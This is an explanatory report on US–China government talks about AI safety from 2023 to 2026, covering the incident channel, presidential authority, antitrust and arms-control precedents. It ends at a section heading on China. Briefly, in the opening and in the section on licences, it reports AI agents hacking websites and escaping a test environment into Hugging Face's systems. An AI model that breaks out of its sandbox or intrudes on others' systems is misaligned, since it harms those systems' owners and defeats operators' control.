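# US–China coordination on AI safety and the role of the White House

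## What the two governments have discussed since 2023

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Since November 2023 the two governments have held official talks, on and off, about the dangers of those systems. The talks have been short, with little substance. They lapsed for well over a year around the change of American presidents and resumed in 2026 with different officials in charge on both sides. By early December 2026 they had led to one statement on nuclear weapons that both governments put in writing, a plan for a warning channel, and some verbal commitments that Washington and Beijing describe differently.

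Three terms come up often in these talks. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. AI systems have already exceeded their bounds in milder ways. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, acknowledged that its own autonomous bots had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists such runaway agents among the risks that concern both countries, along with attacks on infrastructure and help with building bioweapons.

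### How close the two countries' models are

Chinese models trail American ones by some months. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that since 2023 Chinese developers had taken an average of seven months to match the best American score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about four months. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anybody can run the model. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, and American companies keep most of their best ones closed, so this lag roughly indicates the gap between the countries.

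Neither number covers models that companies have not released, and both predate the releases of the past summer and autumn, so the gap may have changed.

The gap is probably larger in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending US limits on chip sales and gave no measurement.

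The gap affects the talks because it shapes what each side thinks it can risk. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told The Straits Times that President Donald Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. That seems plausible for holding talks, but less obviously true for agreeing to limits, since a government that believes it is ahead could see limits as a threat to its lead.

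### Four kinds of coordination

News reports use the term "AI safety talks" for very different things. It helps to distinguish four of them, which range roughly from easy to hard.

The easiest form of coordination is for the two governments to warn each other of incidents. Each keeps all its models and chips, and promises only to tell the other when something has gone badly wrong. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for such warnings in September 2026. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, argued for such a channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

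A promise to keep weapons under human control is more demanding, because a military has to rule out some uses of AI. Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, and Xi made such a promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Where this kind of promise belongs in the order is debatable, because it is very easy to make but could be very hard to keep in a war, and outsiders can hardly tell whether an officer or a machine made a decision.

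Sharing test methods means that specialists on one side show the other how they test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" of this sort. But a good test can reveal sensitive information, such as what the testers know about a weapon or how strong their own best model is.

Limiting development is by far the hardest. An example would be a shared cap on the compute anyone may use to train a single model. Each side would have to give up something it badly wants and trust that the other was doing the same. As far as the public record shows, neither government has proposed such a limit to the other. Chan called a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

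### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

| Date | Place | Who led | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Agreement to open government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center for the US, Yang Tao for China | One exchange of views, no joint text |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
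| May 2026 | Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi | General talk of AI risks; the formal dialogue came later |
| 19–20 September 2026 | New York | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | First AI talks inside the trade negotiations |
| Late September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A standing AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Spoken understanding on military AI |

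Biden and Xi began discussing AI when they met at an estate south of San Francisco. The White House wrote in its summary of the meeting that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the governments. The Chinese foreign ministry also listed a government dialogue on AI among the results, and officials then took six months to arrange one.

Both governments sent mid-level officials to Geneva. Chhabra was a senior director at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each government published its own account, and no second round followed.

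Six months later, when Biden had two months left in office, he and Xi met again in Lima at the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this statement in their readouts.

Trump took office in January 2025 and did not revive the Geneva talks. The two governments spent much of that year in a trade war, with US tariffs and Chinese controls on rare earth minerals. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce but did not start an AI dialogue. About twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the next official talks devoted to AI, a long time in a field where a six-month lead is considered large.

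### New channels in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 chiefly produced trade mechanisms, above all a Board of Trade that would work out tariff cuts. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Beijing and Washington summits together led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The concrete steps date from September.

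Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, took the first of those steps in New York on the weekend before the Washington summit, when they added AI to the eighth round of their trade negotiations. On 24 September a spokesman for the Chinese Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was counting only talks inside the trade channel, which excludes the Biden-era talks in Geneva. The wording also suggests that Beijing regards the new talks as a fresh start rather than a second session of the Geneva ones.

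The session can't have gone very deep. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster, heard from people involved in the Chinese negotiations that time had been very short and that both sides meant to take up specific questions in November. The financial news site Wallstreetcn republished the piece, and its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss") sets out what those questions might be. The governments would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents each must report and how fast. The third item was a wider frame for the discussion that would include China fully and let more countries be heard. This agenda is one outlet's forecast, though the outlet is close to the Chinese side.

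The change in who leads the talks is also important. In 2024, a White House security official and a State Department envoy met a Chinese diplomat. In 2026, the leads were a cabinet secretary and a vice premier, who are far more senior and deal with each other mainly on trade. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. Although he runs his own department, he acts for the White House on AI. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that he had begun the dialogue "at President Donald Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials who can get a president's attention now handle AI, but developments on tariffs and chips can also affect the AI talks.

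Trump and Xi confirmed the results at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that the fact sheet describes a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but does not explain which incidents would qualify. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News found no major breakthrough in these agreements, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

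### "Super intelligence" or AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its version on 26 September. Most of it closely matches the American text, but two differences stand out in the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints one after the other.

One difference is the date of the next exchange. The White House wrote "by November 2026", and the State Council wrote "in November 2026". Read strictly, only the American wording allows a meeting in October, but the difference may just be loose drafting.

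The other difference is the name. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence", a phrase he had said on social media that he disliked. The White House stated that both sides had agreed to use his term. In a report Reuters carried in September, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The Chinese government then kept writing "AI" in its own text, which is better evidence of its position than an American description of what it accepted.

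So far the dispute is about labels, and officials on both sides plainly mean the same technology. But the American label can be misunderstood, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a 22 November essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word this way, about systems "1000x smarter" than people. An "SI incident" in the White House's sense could be an ordinary AI agent breaking into a server, but a reader who knows the older meaning might think the channel is for a kind of emergency nobody has yet seen. If the two governments ever draft a common definition of an incident, they will have to choose one word or explain that the two mean the same.

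### Shenzhen, November 2026

The AI talks had done little to soften the rivalry by the run-up to the third Trump–Xi summit of the year. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent promised cooperation on testing and warnings but also said that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the administration tightened its export controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. On 19 November the presidents met for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit.

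China's account of the meeting is more formal than the American one. Its readout, as summarised by The Straits Times, called for greater coordination on AI safety risks and left out the chip dispute. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and ensure that the technology "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Xi's general remarks about AI beside the more specific American version. In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent described an agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions. VOA found no mention of that agreement in any written statement after the talks.

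Trump also told reporters that day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. It noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in Shenzhen itself he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps he sees a bargain between two leaders as different from regulation by an international body. Until somebody writes the guardrails down, the remark is evidence of little more than his willingness to talk.

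### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue round that both governments had announced for November took place. The Shenzhen summit itself could count, since the presidents discussed AI there and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, but officials appear to have planned a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue takes the stage"), from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November, that preparations were running through the trade negotiations, and that the two teams were settling the agenda and participants partly online. Five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?").

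Neither item is conclusive. Only UDN gives the date, and it also reports that the governments had promised a round within the fourth quarter, a looser commitment than either published. Caixin's caption may only repeat the September announcement. Neither government is known to have published a readout of a session on 27 November. The two presidents did discuss AI in November, but a working round between their officials remains unconfirmed.

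Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time in December, when the United States hosts the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami. Neither government is known to have announced an AI item for that meeting. In Shenzhen the two leaders promised to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the Chinese readout listed more cooperation on AI alongside it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trade may well crowd AI off the agenda, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials must "negotiate night and day" before Miami to hold off further chip controls. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that he would judge the summits by whether the earlier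 agreements turned into working arrangements. For the incident channel, that would mean at least a list of reportable events and a named office on each side, and neither government has published either.

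## What only the White House can supply on the American side

Somebody in Washington must have the power to name an office for the incident channel and decide which events it reports. The president is the obvious candidate, but the claim that he is indispensable can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that without him, the United States cannot make China a promise that is binding or requires it to give something up. The strong claim is that without him, the two countries cannot coordinate usefully on AI safety at all.

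If only the weak version holds, scientists, companies and mid-level officials can accomplish a lot under an indifferent president and need him mainly at the end. If the strong version holds, their work achieves little until he takes an interest. In both versions, the president's side includes the National Security Council staff and anyone acting on his direct instruction, as Bessent did in 2026.

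### Who may speak for the country

The Constitution lets the president receive foreign ambassadors and, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, make treaties. It has no clause on who else may negotiate. The Supreme Court filled much of that gap in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had allowed President Franklin Roosevelt to stop arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had handed over too much of its own power. The Court disagreed, in an opinion by Justice George Sutherland that went well beyond what the case required. He wrote that the president alone has the power "to speak or listen as a representative of the nation".

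Government lawyers have quoted that line ever since, but it is weaker than it sounds. Roosevelt had acted with Congress's permission, so the Court did not need to decide what a president may do against its wishes. The Court faced that question in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. It struck the law down because the president alone decides which foreign states and governments the country recognises. But the justices declined to accept the government's wider claim to exclusive control over diplomacy. They wrote that the executive is "not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" just because a matter is foreign.

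Negotiating an AI agreement falls to the president, while Congress controls funding and holds most of the power to write rules for American companies. Whether the president needs the Senate's consent depends on the legal form he chooses for the agreement.

Congress can even impose restraint on a president who doesn't want it. In 1992 it added a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed the bill, which also paid for a large physics project in his home state of Texas. Russia was already observing its own moratorium, so both countries stopped testing without negotiating.

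That case comes close to refuting the weak version. Bush contributed only his signature, and Congress could have enacted the policy without it by a two-thirds vote of both houses. It overrode Ronald Reagan's veto in 1986 to impose sanctions on South Africa. But Congress cannot easily obtain the other country's half of a bargain. In 1992 it did not need to, because Moscow had already supplied its half. China has offered no comparable restraint on AI for Congress to match, so someone would have to ask for it.

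### The 2011 ban on working with China

Congress has already tried to stop part of the White House from dealing with China on science. A spending law it passed in April 2011 barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using the law's funds to coordinate "bilaterally in any way" with China. The clause came from Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia.

The office's director, John Holdren, nevertheless took part in meetings with Chinese officials in Washington that May. In September, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to most of what Holdren had done. It reasoned that the Constitution lets the president choose who conducts his diplomacy, and that Congress cannot take this choice away by refusing to pay for it.

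The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion in October. It found that the science office had spent about $3,500 on the meetings, violating both the ban and the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending money that Congress has not provided. The GAO said that a law is valid until a court strikes it down, and that its job was to apply the law as Congress had written it. It did not try to refute the constitutional argument.

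Nobody brought a case, so no court settled the dispute. Congress responded by cutting the science office's budget by about a third for the following year. It also renewed the ban in later spending laws, with an exception for activities that the office certifies in advance as posing no risk of passing sensitive technology to China.

The episode supports the president's claim to choose his negotiators, but that support rests only on his own lawyers' opinion. Wolf's clause named two agencies but not the Treasury, so a president who wants to talk to Beijing about AI can get around a ban of this kind by sending an official from an agency it doesn't name. He might then have less technical advice, because providing it is the science office's job and not the Treasury's.

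### Licences, secrets and soldiers

A president's authority to speak for the country would be of little use if the president could not keep the commitments made. An AI agreement might draw on several powers held by different parts of the government.

One is export licensing, through which the Commerce Department decides which companies may sell advanced chips abroad and to whom. American officials insist that these controls are not negotiable, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects the Chinese to raise them anyway. He calls them "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If Washington ever exchanged concessions on chips for concessions on safety, Commerce would have to carry out the deal.

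Sharing intelligence with China also depends on the White House. If American agencies discovered that an AI agent had got into a Chinese power company's network, a useful warning would have to include details that might reveal how they found out. The president has the final say over what the government keeps secret. Agency heads can release some of their own information, but few would want to take responsibility for giving it to Beijing.

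However, companies often know more than intelligence agencies do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. The White House has no special knowledge to contribute in a case like that, but its role would be to pass the facts to a foreign government with official assurance that the United States did not intend an attack.

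The armed forces are the simplest case. The president commands them, and he alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A promise that humans will make the important military decisions is therefore partly a promise about orders he will give. A general or a defence official can explain American doctrine to Chinese counterparts, but cannot bind the president.

### Treasury against Commerce

A public quarrel between departments over chips in November 2026 shows why these powers need somebody above the departments. It concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips. On 13 November, Bessent complained on television that his own department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". The Korea Times' *Bessent blames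 Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes his remarks as an unusually public rebuke. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred looser controls.

Three days later, reporters asked Trump about the dispute. He said one view was that "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to get "down and dirty", and he would not call either wrong. Commerce issued the tighter rules that day, a few hours before Bessent left for Asia with the president. The Los Angeles Times counted this as a defeat for Lutnick. By 20 November Bessent was playing the argument down, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to The Straits Times.

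It is unclear what those instructions were. On 13 November Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later he described the H200, a better chip, as the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. Commerce had already approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to congressional figures running to 11 May, reported in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Bessent may have misspoken the first time, but if the cabinet member closest to the talks cannot describe the policy consistently, Chinese negotiators will have trouble knowing how far to trust an American promise on chips.

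This is good evidence for the weak version, because the departments that wanted tighter rules could not overrule the one with the legal power to issue them, and only the president stands above all of them. It is also a warning, because the president's authority did not produce a quick decision. The disagreement lasted for months and ended only after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed shook the stock market. Lutnick has since agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to the Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

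### Could the companies do it themselves?

American companies build the models, so they might seem able to settle AI safety questions with Chinese companies, or even with the Chinese government, without the White House.

People sometimes cite the Logan Act against private diplomacy of this kind. Congress passed it in 1799, after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to calm an undeclared naval war with France. The Act makes it a crime, with up to three years in prison, for an American to deal with a foreign government without authority to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. That might cover a company's chief executive who tried to broker an AI truce in Beijing, but prosecutors have obtained only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. The law may make company lawyers nervous, but it has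 not kept private Americans from talking to foreign governments.

Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself does not break this rule, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But a coordinated pause, an article in Lawfare points out, is formally an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products. Courts usually treat such limits on output as "illegal per se", meaning that they find a violation without considering whether the agreement did any good.

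A court might be more lenient with an AI pause. Lawfare quotes a Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football, in which the justices weighed the benefits of the limits against the harms, although the football association still lost. But the danger of competition is a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

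Cooperation on tests or standards carries less risk than a pause, though the companies are cautious here too. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, but only models that were already public. A second Lawfare article suggests that they may have feared that going further would draw scrutiny from regulators. They could ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion in advance, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that this often takes months.

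Even without antitrust law, the companies would have no commitment from China. In July 2026, 1,134 people in the AI industry signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The economist Christian Catalini, one of the critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was harsher, saying the companies "could just stop". The law does allow a single company to stop, but a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and gets nothing from China in return.

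### An antitrust defence that starts with the president

There is a legal way for rivals to cooperate, and it begins with the president. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives him powers over industry for national defence, protects companies that join a "voluntary agreement" under his authority. The text in the U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. He can then run the process himself or delegate it to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
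2. At least ten days before approaching any company, that official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. The attorney general must approve the approach.
3. The official issues rules for the talks, after public notice.
4. The companies work out the agreement in meetings with both antitrust agencies, and the official who chairs the meetings has a verbatim transcript made.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably do.

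The agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it or end it early. Companies get a defence in court rather than full immunity. They have to prove they followed the rules and kept within the agreement, and that the president or his delegate "actively supervised" it. The defence covers state antitrust laws as well as federal ones, but it would not protect companies from a European regulator.

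The president could delegate such a process to Bessent but not to the national security adviser in that capacity, because the adviser's post does not require Senate confirmation.

Section 708 remains in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few sections of the Act that do not expire. Congress has to renew most of the others periodically. Those powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and the stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended them only to 11 December. Another Congressional Research Service report, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes a bill that would extend them for five more years.

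The administration is also using the section for two purposes unrelated to AI. On 11 June 2026 Trump found that bottlenecks in making munitions might threaten national defence and delegated the power to the defence secretary in a memorandum in the Federal Register (2026). The Energy Department is using it for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, according to an April notice in the Federal Register (2026).

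Voluntary agreements can take months to set up. In the munitions case, Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, said in June that he had been working on one since around September, CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. The president's delegation came about nine months into that work. Officials moved faster in the pandemic, when an agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, less than five months after Trump had delegated the power. Even that is slow by the AI industry's standards. The section lets officials skip the early consultation for events that damage critical infrastructure, but the president has to invoke this exception personally.

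It is uncertain whether section 708 could cover a slowdown. An agreement must "help provide for the national defense", and the section's title refers to preparedness and expanding production. Agreements to exchange warnings or test results would probably fit. A pause is the opposite of expanding production, so opponents could argue in court that the section doesn't cover it. The government could reply that an uncontrolled AI system threatens national defence as surely as a shortage of missiles does. No court seems to have ruled on anything similar.

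### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The executive branch can also give a company a direct order. On 12 June 2026, an export control directive required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply.

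A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which calls the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

Anthropic obeyed but objected. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government published no technical case to compare with its account. Within three weeks the government had lifted the controls. MLex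 (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had then begun to bring Fable 5 back gradually, while Mythos 5 returned at first only to American organisations.

A president who promised Beijing to hold back a dangerous American model would thus have a tool that works within hours. But export controls govern who gets access to a technology, and the June order did not stop Anthropic from training models or from using these two internally with American staff. A cap on development would need some other power, and possibly a new law.

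The order also came from a department. Anthropic attributed it to "the US government", and the official who confirmed it named Commerce. So it is evidence that the executive branch can control a laboratory, but weaker evidence that the president has to do it himself. Such orders may also weaken an incident channel, which depends on companies admitting quickly that something has gone wrong. Companies may hesitate if an admission can bring an unexplained shutdown the same evening.

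### Geneva and 2026 compared

Comparing the Geneva talks of May 2024 with the talks of 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of presidential involvement. The Geneva talks led to no second round, while the talks that Bessent began on Trump's instruction produced a standing dialogue and an incident channel within days. On its face, this favours the strong version.

The comparison is imperfect because the White House was involved in both cases, though more closely in 2026. The Geneva talks took place because Biden and Xi had agreed to them at Woodside, and one of the two American leads came from the National Security Council staff.

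Several other things had also changed. AI systems were far more capable, and some had begun to break into other people's computers, which gave both governments a concrete problem to discuss. The trade truce had created regular meetings between Bessent and He, so they could add AI to an existing agenda. China sent a vice premier instead of a diplomat. The companies were also asking for help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted chip controls on China to continue but wrote in September that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Any of these changes might have produced a better result than Geneva, even under a less interested president.

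The result was not much better. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the Los Angeles Times judged that the talks had so far produced little that was tangible. The only written statement on AI and weapons is still the one Biden made with Xi in Lima.

The months between the two rounds may be better evidence. After January 2025 no law stopped American officials from meeting the Chinese again in Geneva, but there were no talks until the new president wanted them. A president can apparently end official coordination just by not asking for it. This power is narrower than in the strong version, because it covers only officials, but officials would have to run an incident channel.

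Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. In her view, others can do most of the work once the president has given permission.

### Kennedy and the 1963 test ban

Nuclear arms control offers cases with known outcomes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958 and were stuck on how many inspections each side would allow on its own soil.

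In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed this would satisfy the Americans because he understood that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had mentioned two to four inspections to a Soviet diplomat. Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. Khrushchev felt cheated, and the talks stalled again. Whatever Dean said, the Soviets had mistaken an official's remark for the president's position, and the error set the negotiation back by months.

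Kennedy then took charge himself. His aides prepared a speech with little input from the State Department or the Pentagon, and he gave it at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back. On 2 July Khrushchev offered a ban that left out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, to negotiate, and allowed only a handful of officials to read his cables. Harriman began talks on 15 July and had an agreed text by 25 July.

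Kennedy still had to win support for the treaty at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, backed it on condition that he keep up a vigorous programme of underground tests and stay ready to resume the kinds of tests it banned. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September.

All this fits the weak version well. Only Kennedy could have announced the halt in testing, chosen the narrower ban or struck that bargain with the generals. It fits the strong version less well. Harriman could finish in ten days partly because officials and scientists had spent five years on the technical questions, much of that time with no agreement in sight. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and private citizen, also helped by visiting Khrushchev twice and carrying messages between the two leaders, though with Kennedy's blessing.

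### Nixon, Kissinger and the cost of a back channel

President Richard Nixon controlled his arms talks even more tightly, and the results were worse in some respects. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 under Gerard Smith, the head of the government's arms control agency. Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was secretly discussing the same subject with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

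The secret talks broke a deadlock in which Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences and Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. In May 1971 Nixon announced that the two countries would concentrate on limiting missile defences and, together with that, agree on certain limits on offensive weapons. Smith probably could not have arranged this himself, since he had no authority to change the American position.

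But Smith learned of the secret talks only shortly before the announcement, and Kissinger had been working without most of the government's experts. Kissinger had left open whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, which Smith's delegation had been trying to include. On a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, he accepted Soviet figures of up to 62 submarines and 950 missiles, which critics thought far too generous. When Nixon signed the agreements that May, the delegation was still in Helsinki working on the final wording and had to fly in for the ceremony. Congress approved the agreement on offensive weapons but, in an implied criticism of Kissinger's terms, asked that any future treaty give the two countries equal levels.

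The 2026 talks are somewhat similar. They run through a small circle around the president, and the lead negotiator's expertise is in finance. This arrangement is good for reaching a decision but riskier for defining an "incident" or a "frontier model", where a careless phrase could exempt the systems people worry about. If the officials who test AI models see the text only at the end, they may find, as Smith's delegation did, that the important choices have already been made.

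### When the president's own position is unclear

Kennedy and Nixon both knew what they wanted from Moscow. What Trump wants from Beijing on AI is less clear, which makes his involvement less valuable.

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. But Bessent had already proposed to the Chinese that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi did not confirm Trump's account of China's position. Standing beside Trump a few hours after the post, he spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control".

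Trump's remarks in Shenzhen about guardrails and regulation were just as mixed. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he said in his speech that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed very careful handling, and he promised not to let anything control or restrain it.

Read charitably, most of these statements are compatible, since a warning channel does not restrain anyone's AI. Trump may want to sound tough in public while Bessent negotiates quietly, or Trump may not have made up his mind. The statements fit either explanation, so Chinese officials, like everyone else, have to guess.

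The guess matters because Bessent's promises count only as far as Trump will stand behind them. Kennedy dealt with this problem by committing himself in public. After his American University speech, he could not have resumed atmospheric tests without obvious embarrassment, and Khrushchev could see that. Trump has so far said nothing about AI that would be awkward to take back. He could change that without waiting for Congress or Beijing by signing an order that names the American office responsible for the incident channel and lists what it must report.

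## How China decides and who can speak for it

China has not named an office for the incident channel either. It could choose from at least eight agencies that deal with AI in some way, but their formal titles are a poor guide to who has power. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, maps these agencies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. He warns that parts of his map are informed speculation, because outsiders see little of the turf wars between agencies.

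### From Xi to the ministries

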